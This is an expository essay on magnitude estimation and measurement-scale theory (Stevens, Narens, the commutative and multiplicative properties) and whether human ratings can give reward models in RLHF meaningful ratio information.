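# Magnitude estimation as a source of reward signals, and the ratio tests that would check raters' numbers

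## Measurement scales, human ratings and reward models

Magnitude estimation is a rating method in which people assign numbers to things so that the ratios of the numbers match the ratios of what they perceive. Someone who finds one tone twice as loud as another gives it twice the number. Psychologists developed the method for sensations such as loudness and brightness, but researchers can also use it to rate sentences, essays or a chatbot's answers. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements, which raises a practical question. If a rater gives one answer 10 and another answer to the same question 20, may a training algorithm treat the second as twice as good?

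Whether a rater's 20 means twice as much as their 10 depends on what kind of scale the rater's numbers form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as an object at 30 degrees, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

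### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by their permissible transformations, which are rules for replacing every number on a scale without losing information about the things measured. The fewer such rules a scale permits, the more information its numbers carry. The last column below applies one permissible rule to the ratings 10, 20 and 40.

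| Scale | Permissible transformations | Everyday example | 10, 20 and 40 could equally be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Interval | r → ar + b, with a positive | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | 50, 70 and 110 |
| Ratio | r → ar, with a positive | length in inches or centimetres | 25, 50 and 100 |

If the ratings are ordinal, they give only the order of the answers, with the third best and the first worst. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. The step from the second answer to the third is twice the step from the first to the second, and this remains true when the ratings become 50, 70 and 110. The statement "the second answer is twice as good as the first" remains true only on a ratio scale. Ratio scales also have a true zero, which here would be an answer with no quality at all.

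Even comparing averages depends on these distinctions. If two raters give answer A a 1 and a 5, and answer B a 2 and a 3, A has the higher average. Stretching the bottom of the scale so that 2 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 4.5, while 1 and 5 stay the same, preserves the order of the ratings but gives B the higher average. Stevens noted that psychologists average ordinal numbers all the time, often with fruitful results. He saw no point in outlawing the practice, but advised caution about the conclusions.

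Stevens later added another type, the log-interval scale, on which all the numbers can be multiplied by a positive constant and raised to the same positive power. Ratings of 10, 20 and 40 could then equally be 100, 400 and 1,600. Equal ratios stay equal, but "twice" becomes "four times". Ratings can therefore put ratios in the correct order without showing how large each ratio is.

The digits alone don't show whether ratings of answers form a ratio scale. The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens (1981) argued that assuming a certain type of scale is proper for a variable means making empirical assumptions about that variable. The claim that the ratings form a ratio scale is therefore a claim about raters, and it may be false.

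### How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of answers to train a language model, because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the work into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the developers have the original language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from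 its starting point.

Most developers collect human judgements by asking people to choose between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed since its last update, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model trained on this record receives the direction of the preference but not its size.

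The same person may rate the same response differently depending on mood, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), whereas a choice between two responses does not require consistent absolute ratings. People also use the same scale differently. PRISM has ratings from 0 to 100 as well as choices, and Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate straight line for each of 1,394 raters, from the reward model's score to that person's ratings. The lines differed in intercept and slope. Because each person had supplied only a few ratings, Raj pulled each line towards the average line. The resulting lines predicted held-out ratings with 8.58% less error than one line for everybody. In the table's terms, each rater has their own a and b, so one person's 20 need not equal another's.

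To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses a and b have rewards r_a and r_b, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

When two options have equal rewards, people pick each half the time. If *a*'s reward is higher by 1, people pick *a* about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

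The formula assumes that each response to a prompt has one underlying score, and that the chance of a rater choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores, rising along a fixed S-shaped curve as the gap widens. Hesitation and disagreement therefore count as evidence of a small gap, which is a strong assumption. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions, differences in expertise and disagreement about values, but justifies the model on the grounds that it yields a simple training objective. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that pairwise data can determine differences between rewards but never their absolute level.

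The formula can also be written with ratios. Lambert starts from a positive "strength" p for each response, where p = exp(r), and the chance that a beats b is p_a / (p_a + p_b). A response with twice its rival's strength therefore wins two times out of three. This ratio describes the odds of a choice and does not imply that anyone finds the response twice as good.

### What a choice leaves out

If a person chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, those choices don't show which preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and explains why strength matters. Suppose a system must choose between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The order of the outcomes (good, mediocre, catastrophic) is not enough to decide. The gamble may be worth taking if the good outcome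 is far better than the mediocre one, but it is foolish if the difference is slight.

The same gap appears across prompts, even when no outcome is uncertain. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine comparing two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. Model B has nicer style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons.

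Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility theorem by proving that no algorithm that uses only pairwise choices is guaranteed to find the model people would most like to have. They consider two models, each better than the other on one prompt, and two users who agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The users make identical choices, so any algorithm ends up with the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

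A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that the theorem treats each choice as fixed, while the formula infers strength of preference from how often people make a choice. Whitfill and Slocum answer that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both pairs about the same gap. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which gives no frequency at all. The spelling example seems to me the more serious objection, because collecting more choices would not fix it.

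One remedy is to ask for graded choices, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", but someone then has to decide how much each grade counts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Meta's Llama 2 gave four grades the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 and required a bigger reward gap for a higher grade. The developers chose these numbers rather than getting them from the raters, and Afsharrad and colleagues ask what could justify making a strong preference count two or three times as much as a weak one. Their own method assumes only that the grades are ordered and learns the boundaries between them from the data. Lambert reports that most developers discard the grades and keep only the direction of the choice; Meta dropped its graded term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

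Another remedy is to ask raters directly how much better one response is, as well as which is better. This is called cardinal feedback. Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. In one test they used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that a person could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated sums favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices alone. The sums evidently contained information that the choices lacked, though the setting was tiny and nobody actually paid.

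Ratio ratings could provide the same information without asking raters about money. A rater who gives three answers 10, 20 and 60 has stated both their order and how strongly each is preferred to the others. The scale has no top category, so a superb answer and a good one need not get the same rating. If the rater also keeps to one standard from prompt to prompt, ratings of a medical correction and a stylistic touch-up are on a common scale. Stevens, who devised magnitude estimation, assumed that it produces ratio scales. Forty years after his paper on scale types appeared, Narens and Luce (1986) argued in *Measurement* that this assumption is extremely difficult to defend and that establishing it takes more than intuition.

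### Three separate questions

Whether a training algorithm may take "twice as good" literally depends on three things that are easy to run together.

If a rater's numbers have ratio structure, "twice" should mean the same thing wherever on the scale the rater applies it, whatever that meaning is. Ratings may not even reliably show which of two items a person prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-known finding that people will choose A over B and yet rate B higher. It also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But inconsistency in some raters and tasks does not rule out ratio structure in others, and Narens found a way to test for it using what is now called the commutative property.

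A rater's numbers are veridical if they can be taken at face value, so that "six times" denotes a ratio of six. If a rater always says "twice" when one answer strikes them as one and a half times as good as another, their judgements have ratio structure, but their numbers are not veridical. Numbers that fail a second test from Narens, the multiplicative property, cannot be taken at face value, even if they have ratio structure.

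Reward training may need less than a ratio scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying all rewards by one positive constant, or adding a different constant for each prompt, leaves the ranking of models unchanged. But a mistake about ratios also distorts differences. Suppose a rater who says "twice" when the true ratio is one and a half gives three answers 10, 20 and 40. The true magnitudes are then in the proportion 10 to 15 to 22.5. The rater's numbers make the second step twice as large as the first, when it is really one and a half times as large, so even an algorithm that uses only differences gets the wrong ones.

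## How magnitude estimation works and what Stevens concluded

Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s. He and his colleagues also used related tasks, in which people adjusted a stimulus to match a number or adjusted one sensation to match another. The choice of task affects the results.

### The tasks

In magnitude estimation with a standard, the experimenter presents one stimulus, called the standard, and gives it a number, called the modulus. In a teaching example from Hanover College, the modulus is 20, so a participant who finds the next stimulus twice as intense should answer 40. The choice of 20 is arbitrary. If people judge ratios, raising the modulus to 100 should multiply all their answers by five.

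Participants can also choose their own numbers. *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (Stevens and Greenbaum, 1966) reprints the instructions for a loudness experiment of this kind. Listeners could give the first noise any number they liked, and were then told to "assign numbers proportional to your subjective impression". For example, a noise that sounded a fifth as loud as the first should get a fifth of its number. Stevens and Greenbaum thought a fixed modulus constrained people needlessly. Letting each person start from a different number also helped keep the answers from clustering on the same round numbers.

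Ratio production, which Stevens called magnitude production, reverses the task. The listener hears a noise that the experimenter calls 10, and the experimenter then reads out other numbers. If the number is 30, the listener adjusts the noise until it seems three times as loud as the first. The instructions recommend approaching the right level from both above and below.

Cross-modality matching uses no numbers. In one experiment, ten people adjusted a noise until it seemed as loud as a light was bright, and in another session they adjusted the light to match the noise. Stevens and Greenbaum saw no deep difference between this and the other tasks. They thought that someone who calls a noise 30 is matching it to a number, much as they might match it to a light.

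### From one listener's numbers to a power law

Suppose a listener hears noises of five different lengths in mixed order and judges how long each one seems. The answers below are invented.

| Duration in seconds | Listener's number | Logarithm of duration | Logarithm of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.90 | 1.51 |

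Stevens proposed that perceived magnitude is a power function of physical intensity:

ψ = kI^a

Here I is the physical intensity (in this case the duration), ψ is the perceived magnitude, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the sense. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log ψ = log k + a log I

The exponent is now the slope. From the first row to the last, the logarithm of the listener's number rises by 1.03 and the logarithm of the duration by 1.20, so the slope must be close to 0.86. The line that best fits all five points has a slope of 0.87, and k is about 5.3, the number the line predicts for a one-second noise. With this exponent, doubling the duration multiplies the listener's number by about 1.83.

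Stevens combined several people's answers by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. This is the same as averaging their logarithms. Someone who uses numbers ten times as large as everyone else's would dominate an ordinary average, but in a geometric mean they raise the group's line without changing its slope. The slope of the group's line is the average of the individual slopes.

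The invented sheet imitates a real experiment in which ten people judged noises lasting between 0.3 and 7 seconds, twice each and with no modulus. The geometric means of their judgments rose from 1.37 for the shortest noise to 20.8 for the longest, with a slope of 0.87.

Stevens and others fitted the power law to dozens of sensations. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists many of them, with the effect of doubling the stimulus:

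| Sensation | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Loudness (by sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Sweetness of sucrose | 1.3 | 2.46 |
| Muscle force | 1.7 | 3.25 |

According to the first row, a target needs about eight times as much light to look twice as bright.

Nobody can draw this kind of graph for a chatbot's answers, because an answer has no physical intensity to plot on the horizontal axis. So nobody can use a good power-law fit, which was a large part of Stevens's case for the senses, to argue that ratings of answers form a ratio scale.

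### Stevens's ratio-scale claim

Stevens reasoned that people who follow instructions to judge ratios produce numbers whose ratios mean something. His own survey of methods, *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, classified tasks by what the observer has to judge, with order, intervals, ratios and magnitudes as separate entries. The numbers also behaved well. They followed one simple law for sense after sense, and he concluded that magnitude estimation yields ratio scales of sensation. He never backed this with a formal theory of measurement, as Bernasconi and Seri (2016) point out in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*

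A person who gives three stimuli the numbers 10, 20 and 40 may perceive ratios of two and report them correctly. They may instead say "twice" for ratios of one and a half, like the rater imagined earlier. Or they may perceive no ratios at all, only two equal steps, and double their number for each step. The numbers are the same in all three cases, and none can be inconsistent with another, so we can't tell from them what type of scale they form. A test needs judgements that could turn out to be inconsistent, such as those used to check Narens's commutative and multiplicative properties.

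Fitting a curve shows that listeners' numbers are regularly related to sound pressure, but it leaves open the point at issue, which is how the numbers relate to the sensation. Suppose perceived loudness rises by one equal step each time sound pressure doubles, and a listener who has to answer in ratios multiplies their number by 1.59 for each step. Their answers will follow a power law exactly, with Stevens's exponent of 0.67, even though they never perceived a ratio. Whether people actually judge differences when asked for ratios is a separate and much-studied question.

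Cross-modality matches are good evidence that people use numbers consistently, but not that their numbers accurately report what they perceive. If brightness has an exponent of 0.33 and loudness one of 0.67, then a hundredfold increase in light should match roughly a tenfold increase in sound pressure, and an experimenter can test this without asking for any numbers. Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, mention many experiments in which number judgements predicted direct matches. But if everybody reported the square of what they perceive, both exponents would double, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the predicted match. More generally, the prediction succeeds as long as people distort numbers in the same way for lights as for sounds.

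Bernasconi and Seri quote Stevens's recollection that in 1953 he had "no assurance that it would be proper to average" data from different people. He went ahead because his first few observers agreed with one another.

Averaging can hide the fact that individuals don't follow a power law. For example, two people might judge stimuli with intensities 1, 10 and 100. One answers 1, 20 and 100, and the other answers 1, 5 and 100. Neither follows a power law, because each person's answers form a bent line when plotted on logarithmic axes. But the geometric means of their answers are 1, 10 and 100, which exactly fit a power law with an exponent of 1.

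Bernasconi and Seri show mathematically why the power law tends to fit better after observers' data are averaged, whether or not the individuals obey it. Some early studies confirmed the law for single observers and others rejected it. Later work found that it may not be the best description of everyone. Green and Luce warned in 1974 against averaging over observers unless one is quite sure of the form of the individual curves. Few researchers seem to have worried about this. A literature search that Bernasconi and Seri cite found 193 publications from 2000 to 2013 with "magnitude estimation" in the title, and only two of them fitted anything more general than the power law.

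### How the experiment changes the exponent

The exponent depends on which stimuli the experimenter chooses, so it doesn't describe only the sense being measured. Wider ranges of stimuli tend to give smaller exponents. Poulton estimated in 1968 that stimulus range alone accounted for about a third of the variance in Stevens's table of exponents. Bernasconi and Seri caution that most of this evidence comes from group data, and that the few studies of individuals disagree about the effect.

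The position of the standard also affects the exponent. In 1955, Engen and Levy had 60 people judge weights and brightnesses against a low, middle or high standard, and the middle standard gave the largest exponent. This is a problem for the ratio-scale claim in particular, because on a ratio scale changing the standard should multiply every answer by the same constant and leave the exponent unchanged.

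Jesteadt, Luce and Green (1977), in *Sequential Effects in Judgments of Loudness*, found that a loudness estimate depends on the trial just before it but not on earlier trials. The resemblance between successive estimates depends on the difference in decibels between the two sounds.

A larger discrepancy appears between estimation and production. Stevens and Greenbaum found that people narrow the range of whatever they control, and called this the regression effect. When people choose the numbers, they avoid very large and very small ones, which flattens the line. When they adjust the stimuli, they avoid very strong and very weak ones, so the same spread of numbers covers a narrower spread of stimuli and the line gets steeper. For the duration of noises, the exponent was 0.87 by estimation and 1.20 by production. Perceived duration grows more slowly than real duration according to the first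 figure, and faster according to the second.

For individuals the gap can be very large. Stevens and Greenbaum searched past experiments for extreme cases and found a listener, K, whose loudness exponent was 0.4 by estimation and 0.9 by production. Doubling the stimulus therefore multiplies K's perceived loudness by 1.3 according to estimation and by 1.9 according to production. The geometric mean of the two exponents is 0.6, which is also the international engineering standard for loudness. But Stevens and Greenbaum doubted that the errors in two such different tasks would cancel exactly, and suggested treating estimation as a lower bound on the exponent and production as an upper bound.

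Differences between people can't explain why experiments found higher exponents for production than for estimation, because pooling people's data should by itself make the production exponents lower. Rule proved in *Average Exponent from Magnitude Production* that, under the usual procedures, a group's production exponent is the harmonic mean of the individual exponents. For two people with exponents of 0.5 and 1, that is 0.67, whereas pooled estimation would give the ordinary average, 0.75. A later paper, *Analogs in Luce's Global Psychophysical Theory of Stevens's Psychophysical Regression Effect*, suggests that the exponents differ because people supply their own reference signals and use different ones in the two tasks.

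Stevens and Greenbaum also noticed that harder judgements usually make the estimation line flatter. If the same is true of text, raters who struggle to compare two answers will tend to give ratios too close to 1, and a reward model trained on those ratios would learn to treat hard comparisons as unimportant.

### A test with two influences on brightness

In 1972, the psychologist David Weiss found a way to detect distortion in magnitude estimates. He varied two things that affect the same sensation and looked at how the judgements combined. Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021) repeated the test in *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*. Their participants judged the brightness of a grey disk at the centre of a larger grey square. A disk looks darker when its surround is lighter, so its brightness depends on both the disk and the square. Masin and colleagues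 combined the luminances of disk and square in a 3 × 4 design, giving twelve displays.

Suppose that a lighter surround always reduces the disk's brightness by the same amount. Three disks might then have brightnesses of 4, 6 and 8 in a dark surround and 2, 4 and 6 in a light one. These values form two parallel lines when plotted against the disk's luminance. If people's numbers grew as the square of the brightness, they would be 16, 36 and 64 in the dark surround and 4, 16 and 36 in the light one. The gap between the lines would widen from 12 to 20 to 28, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the surround has more effect on bright disks.

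One group of participants used graphic ratings, and their lines were roughly parallel. A second group made magnitude estimates, and their lines spread apart. A third group did ratio estimation, which also asks for ratios but does not require mental multiplication or division, and their lines were roughly parallel again. In magnitude estimation with a modulus of 20, someone who sees a ratio of one and a half has to work out that the answer is 30. Masin and colleagues conclude that this mental arithmetic may be what distorts magnitude estimates.

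Parallel lines validate the graphic ratings only if the two influences add, and the experiment alone can't establish that. But two ways of asking for ratios gave different patterns for the same displays, so at most one set of numbers can be proportional to perceived brightness. It would be worth knowing whether raters of text also do better when they state a ratio directly.

### Do people use numbers on an absolute scale?

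The psychologist Jozef Zwislocki went further than Stevens and concluded, from the way people handle a modulus, that they naturally judge on an absolute scale. A ratio scale can use any unit, but an absolute scale has a fixed unit, so a given loudness corresponds to a particular number. Zwislocki thought people learn to judge this way as children, by counting objects.

In one study that Zwislocki and Goodman describe, the experimenter played listeners a tone and called it 10. The tone was repeated throughout the session without its label, and by the end listeners gave it 2.08 on average, close to the number people give such a tone when nobody imposes a modulus. This suggests that showing raters a reference answer once may not hold them to a common scale.

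In their experiments, Zwislocki and Goodman told people to choose any number that felt as large as the sensation. Listeners who started with a faint tone gave it a small number, and those who started with a loud one gave it a large number, although neither group had heard anything to compare it with. In another experiment, six adults and twelve children aged five and six judged the lengths of lines. The children knew no fractions and few numbers above 99, but within the range they knew, their average numbers matched the adults'. They said 1 for short lines to which the adults gave fractions.

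Even on this evidence, each person has their own scale. People's units varied by more than a factor of ten, and only the averages of groups of about ten people agreed, to within a factor of about two.

Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested the claim that numbers attach to sensations absolutely, using areas of triangles. In one experiment, 20 students followed instructions closely modelled on Zwislocki's. Half saw five small triangles and then five large ones, and the other half saw the large ones first. If the claim were true, the order should make no difference. But students who started with the small triangles gave the large ones an average of about 54, while those who started with the large ones gave them about 14. The difference for the small triangles was not statistically significant. Foley and colleagues suggest that people start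 near the middle of the numbers they expect to use, to leave room in both directions, and then try to stay consistent with that start.

In another of their experiments, the order also changed the exponent. With the projector in its far position, whichever set of triangles came first had an exponent of 0.81, and the set that came second had an exponent of 0.66 or 0.62.

Foley and colleagues then read the values off Zwislocki and Goodman's published graphs. Listeners' average number for an 80-decibel tone ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on which tone they had heard first, an effect Zwislocki and Goodman had described as small. The slope was also about twice as steep for production as for estimation, although the absolute theory requires the two to agree.

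Foley and colleagues accept that people bring habits with numbers into the laboratory and partly keep them whatever the experimenter says. They think each judgement mixes those habits with what the person has seen so far in the session. Stevens suspected something similar in 1956, when he remarked that a listener who calls a tone five times as loud as the standard also seems to be trying to say that it is very loud.

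## The commutative and multiplicative properties

A listener who calls a tone "five times as loud" may partly mean "very loud", so the word "five" might not stand for the number 5. In 1996 Narens published a theory of magnitude estimation in which he treated the word as a label for something the person does. He then worked out how people would have to behave before anyone could replace the label with a number. Experimenters can check these conditions because they concern behaviour.

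### Numerals and numbers

A numeral is a word or sign, such as "three" or "3", that names a number. The number has mathematical properties, such as being half of six. Someone told to "make this tone three times as loud" is responding to a numeral, which they may or may not treat as the number three. The experimenter can't tell which from a single adjustment, because the only information available is the starting tone, the numeral and the tone the person chose.

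Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, writes this record as

f_p(x) = y

meaning that a person who starts from stimulus x and hears the numeral p ends at stimulus y. So f_3 is the whole pattern of what someone does on hearing "three times", from every starting point. Estimates fit the same notation. If a person hears two tones and says that y is three times as loud as x, that also counts as f_3(x) = y. The notation does need a pair of stimuli, so it doesn't apply directly when people give numbers to single stimuli without a standard.

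Stevens took such a record to mean that ψ(y)/ψ(x) = p, where ψ is perceived magnitude. In *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement*, Narens (1997) called this practice of treating the instruction "s times" as multiplication by s "strange, unfounded, and non-rigorous", though he acknowledged that many important findings depend on it. In 1954, the psychologist Garner had made the weaker assumption that each numeral stands for a fixed ratio, the same for quiet tones as for loud ones, but not necessarily the ratio it names. Under this assumption, "three times" could mean a ratio of 2.6 instead of the 3 that Stevens assumed, provided it meant 2.6 at every loudness.

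Both assumptions involve ψ, which nobody can observe. Narens therefore sorts assumptions into physical, behavioural and cognitive ones. That tones can be ordered from weakest to strongest is a physical assumption. The cognitive assumptions are that a tone produces a sensation, that the person uses the instruction to work out which sensation to aim for, and that they then pick the tone that produces it. The commutative and multiplicative properties are behavioural because they refer only to stimuli and instructions, so an experimenter can test them without a theory of the sensation.

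### The two properties

Suppose a person makes a tone twice as loud and later, starting from the tone they produced, makes it three times as loud. On other trials they triple first and double second. The commutative property holds if both routes end at the same tone:

f_3(f_2(x)) = f_2(f_3(x))

or, for any two numerals, f_q(f_p(x)) = f_p(f_q(x)).

The multiplicative property holds if the two-step route also ends where a single instruction would:

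f_3(f_2(x)) = f_6(x)

or, in general, f_q(f_p(x)) = f_r(x) whenever r = pq.

Only the multiplicative property uses arithmetic. An experimenter could replace "twice" and "three times" with a red light and a green light, teach people what each one meant, and still test the commutative property by checking whether red then green gives the same tone as green then red. But the experimenter could not test the multiplicative property, because colours cannot be multiplied.

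Anyone who satisfies the multiplicative property also satisfies the commutative one. Since 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 are both 6, both two-step routes have to match "six times", so they have to match each other. The reverse does not follow, because the two routes can match each other and still be far from "six times".

The commutative property bears on ratios because it tests whether "twice" means the same thing at different levels of the scale. Suppose that "twice" takes tone a to tone b, and that "three times" takes a up to a′ and b up to b′. If "twice" means the same thing at this higher level, then b′ should be twice a′. Doubling a and then tripling gives b′, and tripling a and then doubling gives twice a′. The commutative property is exactly the condition that these two tones are the same. Whenever it holds, "three times" carries every "twice" pair to another "twice" pair, so "twice" keeps its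 meaning all the way up the scale.

People could easily fail the commutativity test. Someone might double the magnitude on hearing "twice" but treat "three times" as a request for a big step and always add 20 units. Starting from a magnitude of 10, they would double to 20 and then add 20 to reach 40. In the other order, they would add 20 to reach 30 and then double to 60. Their "three times" triples a magnitude of 10 but only doubles a magnitude of 20, so no single ratio describes it.

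### The supporting conditions

The two properties do not produce a scale without help. Narens adds conditions about the stimuli and about how people respond to whole-number instructions:

- The stimuli form a continuum, like the settings of a volume knob. With any one instruction, a stronger starting point gives a stronger result, and every stimulus is the result of some starting point.
- "One times" leaves the stimulus as it was.
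- No instruction of the form "p times" makes a stimulus weaker, and a bigger numeral always gives a stronger result.
- However weak one stimulus and however strong another, some numeral is big enough to take the weak one past the strong one.
- However close together two stimuli are, there is a third between them, and a whole number m, such that m times the third matches m + 1 times the weaker one.

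The last two assumptions resemble the Archimedean condition in the theory of length, under which no length is infinitely greater than another. All of the assumptions are idealisations, because real listeners can't adjust a tone with unlimited precision and experimenters limit how loud they can make it.

Given these conditions, Narens proves two theorems. The multiplicative property holds exactly when there is a scale ψ on which "n times" multiplies magnitude by n, for every whole number n. The commutative property holds exactly when there is a scale ψ on which "n times" multiplies magnitude by a constant for each n, which need not equal n. In both cases ψ is a ratio scale once the constants are fixed. The first theorem corresponds to Stevens's assumption and the second to Garner's. Narens conjectured in 1996 that the multiplicative property was too strong to hold in practice, and experiments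 have mostly supported this.

Half of the second theorem has a short proof. Suppose loudness forms a ratio scale, and let F(t) be the loudness a person produces on hearing "three times" when the starting loudness is t. On a ratio scale the unit is arbitrary, so the rule F has to look the same in every unit. If a change of unit multiplies every loudness by s, then the person's result must be multiplied by s too:

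F(st) = sF(t)

Setting t to 1 gives F(s) = sF(1), so F multiplies every loudness by the same number, F(1). The same argument applies to "twice". Two multiplications give the same result in either order, so judgements that form a ratio scale must satisfy the commutative property. A reliable violation therefore rules out a ratio scale, however orderly the person's numbers look.

The proof in the other direction shows how a scale can be derived from behaviour alone. It is easiest to follow in a version of the theory that has a numeral for every positive number, and in which, for any two stimuli, some numeral leads from the first to the second. Suppose that applying "twice" and then "three times" to tone x leads to tone z. Some single numeral r also leads from x to z. For any other starting tone y, some numeral s leads from x to y, so applying "twice" and then "three times" to y is the same as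 applying s, "twice" and "three times", in that order, to x. By the commutative property, s can instead come last, after "twice" and "three times" have taken x to z. Since r also takes x to z, the result is the same as applying r and then s to x. By the same property, this equals applying s and then r to x, which is the same as applying r to y because s takes x to y. The numeral r therefore has the same effect as "twice" and then "three times" from every starting tone.

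Because every pair of instructions is equivalent to a single instruction, instructions combine as positive numbers do under multiplication. One can give a reference tone the value 1 and work out the values of all the others. Under the commutative property alone, r could be "nine" or "nineteen", and the multiplicative property adds only the claim that r is "six".

### Both properties in the separable representation

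The weaker theorem amounts to an equation that later researchers call the separable representation:

ψ(y)/ψ(x) = W(p)

The stated ratio of y to x is p, and the distortion function W turns it into the ratio the person acts on. The name reflects the idea that people may distort the stimuli (described by ψ) and the numbers (described by W) independently. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2005), in *Estimation of Separable Representations in Psychophysical Experiments*, note that this is Narens's model, except that Narens does not assume p is a number. In his version, W takes a numeral and returns a number.

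In this model the commutative property holds whatever the shape of W. Someone who starts at x and hears "p times" moves to a stimulus with magnitude W(p)ψ(x). If they then hear "q times", they move to one with magnitude W(q)W(p)ψ(x). The opposite order gives W(p)W(q)ψ(x), which is equal.

The multiplicative property does restrict W. The single instruction "pq times" leads to W(pq)ψ(x), so the property holds only if

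W(pq) = W(p)W(q)

for all p and q. If W is increasing, this forces it to be a power function, W(p) = p^k. To see why, start with "twice". The equation gives W(4) = W(2)², W(8) = W(2)³ and so on, so every power of two is settled as soon as W(2) is. Write W(2) as 2^k. Other numbers then have no freedom left. For example, 3 multiplied by itself ten times is 59,049, which lies between 2^15 and 2^16. Because W is increasing, W(3)^10 must lie between 2^(15k) and 2^(16k), which puts W(3) between 2^(1.5k) and 2^(1.6k). Higher powers of 3 narrow the gap further, until the only value left for W(3) is 3^k.

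The table compares four imaginary people. Each entry is the true ratio between where the person ends and where they started.

| W(p), for p of 1 or more | "Twice" | "Three times" | "Twice", then "three times" | "Three times", then "twice" | "Six times" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| p^0.585 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 1 + 1.5 ln p | 2.04 | 2.65 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 3.69 |
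| 1.2p | 2.40 | 3.60 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 7.20 |

All four pass the commutative test, but only the first two pass the multiplicative one. The person in the third row produces roughly the right ratio for "twice" but falls further short as the numerals get bigger. Asked for six times, they produce a ratio of 3.69. An experimenter would have to ask for nearly nineteen times to get them to 5.40 in one step. A logarithmic W like this one is a serious candidate, because Augustin (2010), in *Extensions of Narens' theory of ratio magnitude estimation*, derived results suggesting that the function that converts numerals into numbers is either a power function or a logarithmic one. Experiments are needed to determine its actual shape.

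The person in the fourth row fails for a different reason. Their numbers are proportional to the ratios they produce, but every adjustment overshoots by 20%, so the two-step route overshoots twice and ends higher than the single step. Bernasconi and Seri explain that the multiplicative property requires W(1) to equal 1, since W(1)W(q) has to equal W(q). They credit Luce with pointing out in 2005 that W may still be a power function multiplied by a constant when the property fails. Such a person also breaks Narens's condition that "one times" leaves a stimulus unchanged. An experimenter can check this by asking for a match, which should show the same 20% overshoot.

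### Why the power can be set to 1

The person in the second row says "twice" for a ratio of one and a half, like the rater in the earlier examples, yet passes both tests. This isn't a flaw in the experiment. If ψ(y)/ψ(x) = W(p), then raising both sides to any positive power c gives

ψ(y)^c / ψ(x)^c = W(p)^c

which is true of exactly the same stimuli and numerals. The pair ψ^c and W^c therefore fits a person's judgements just as well as ψ and W do, and no amount of data of this kind can favour one pair over the other.

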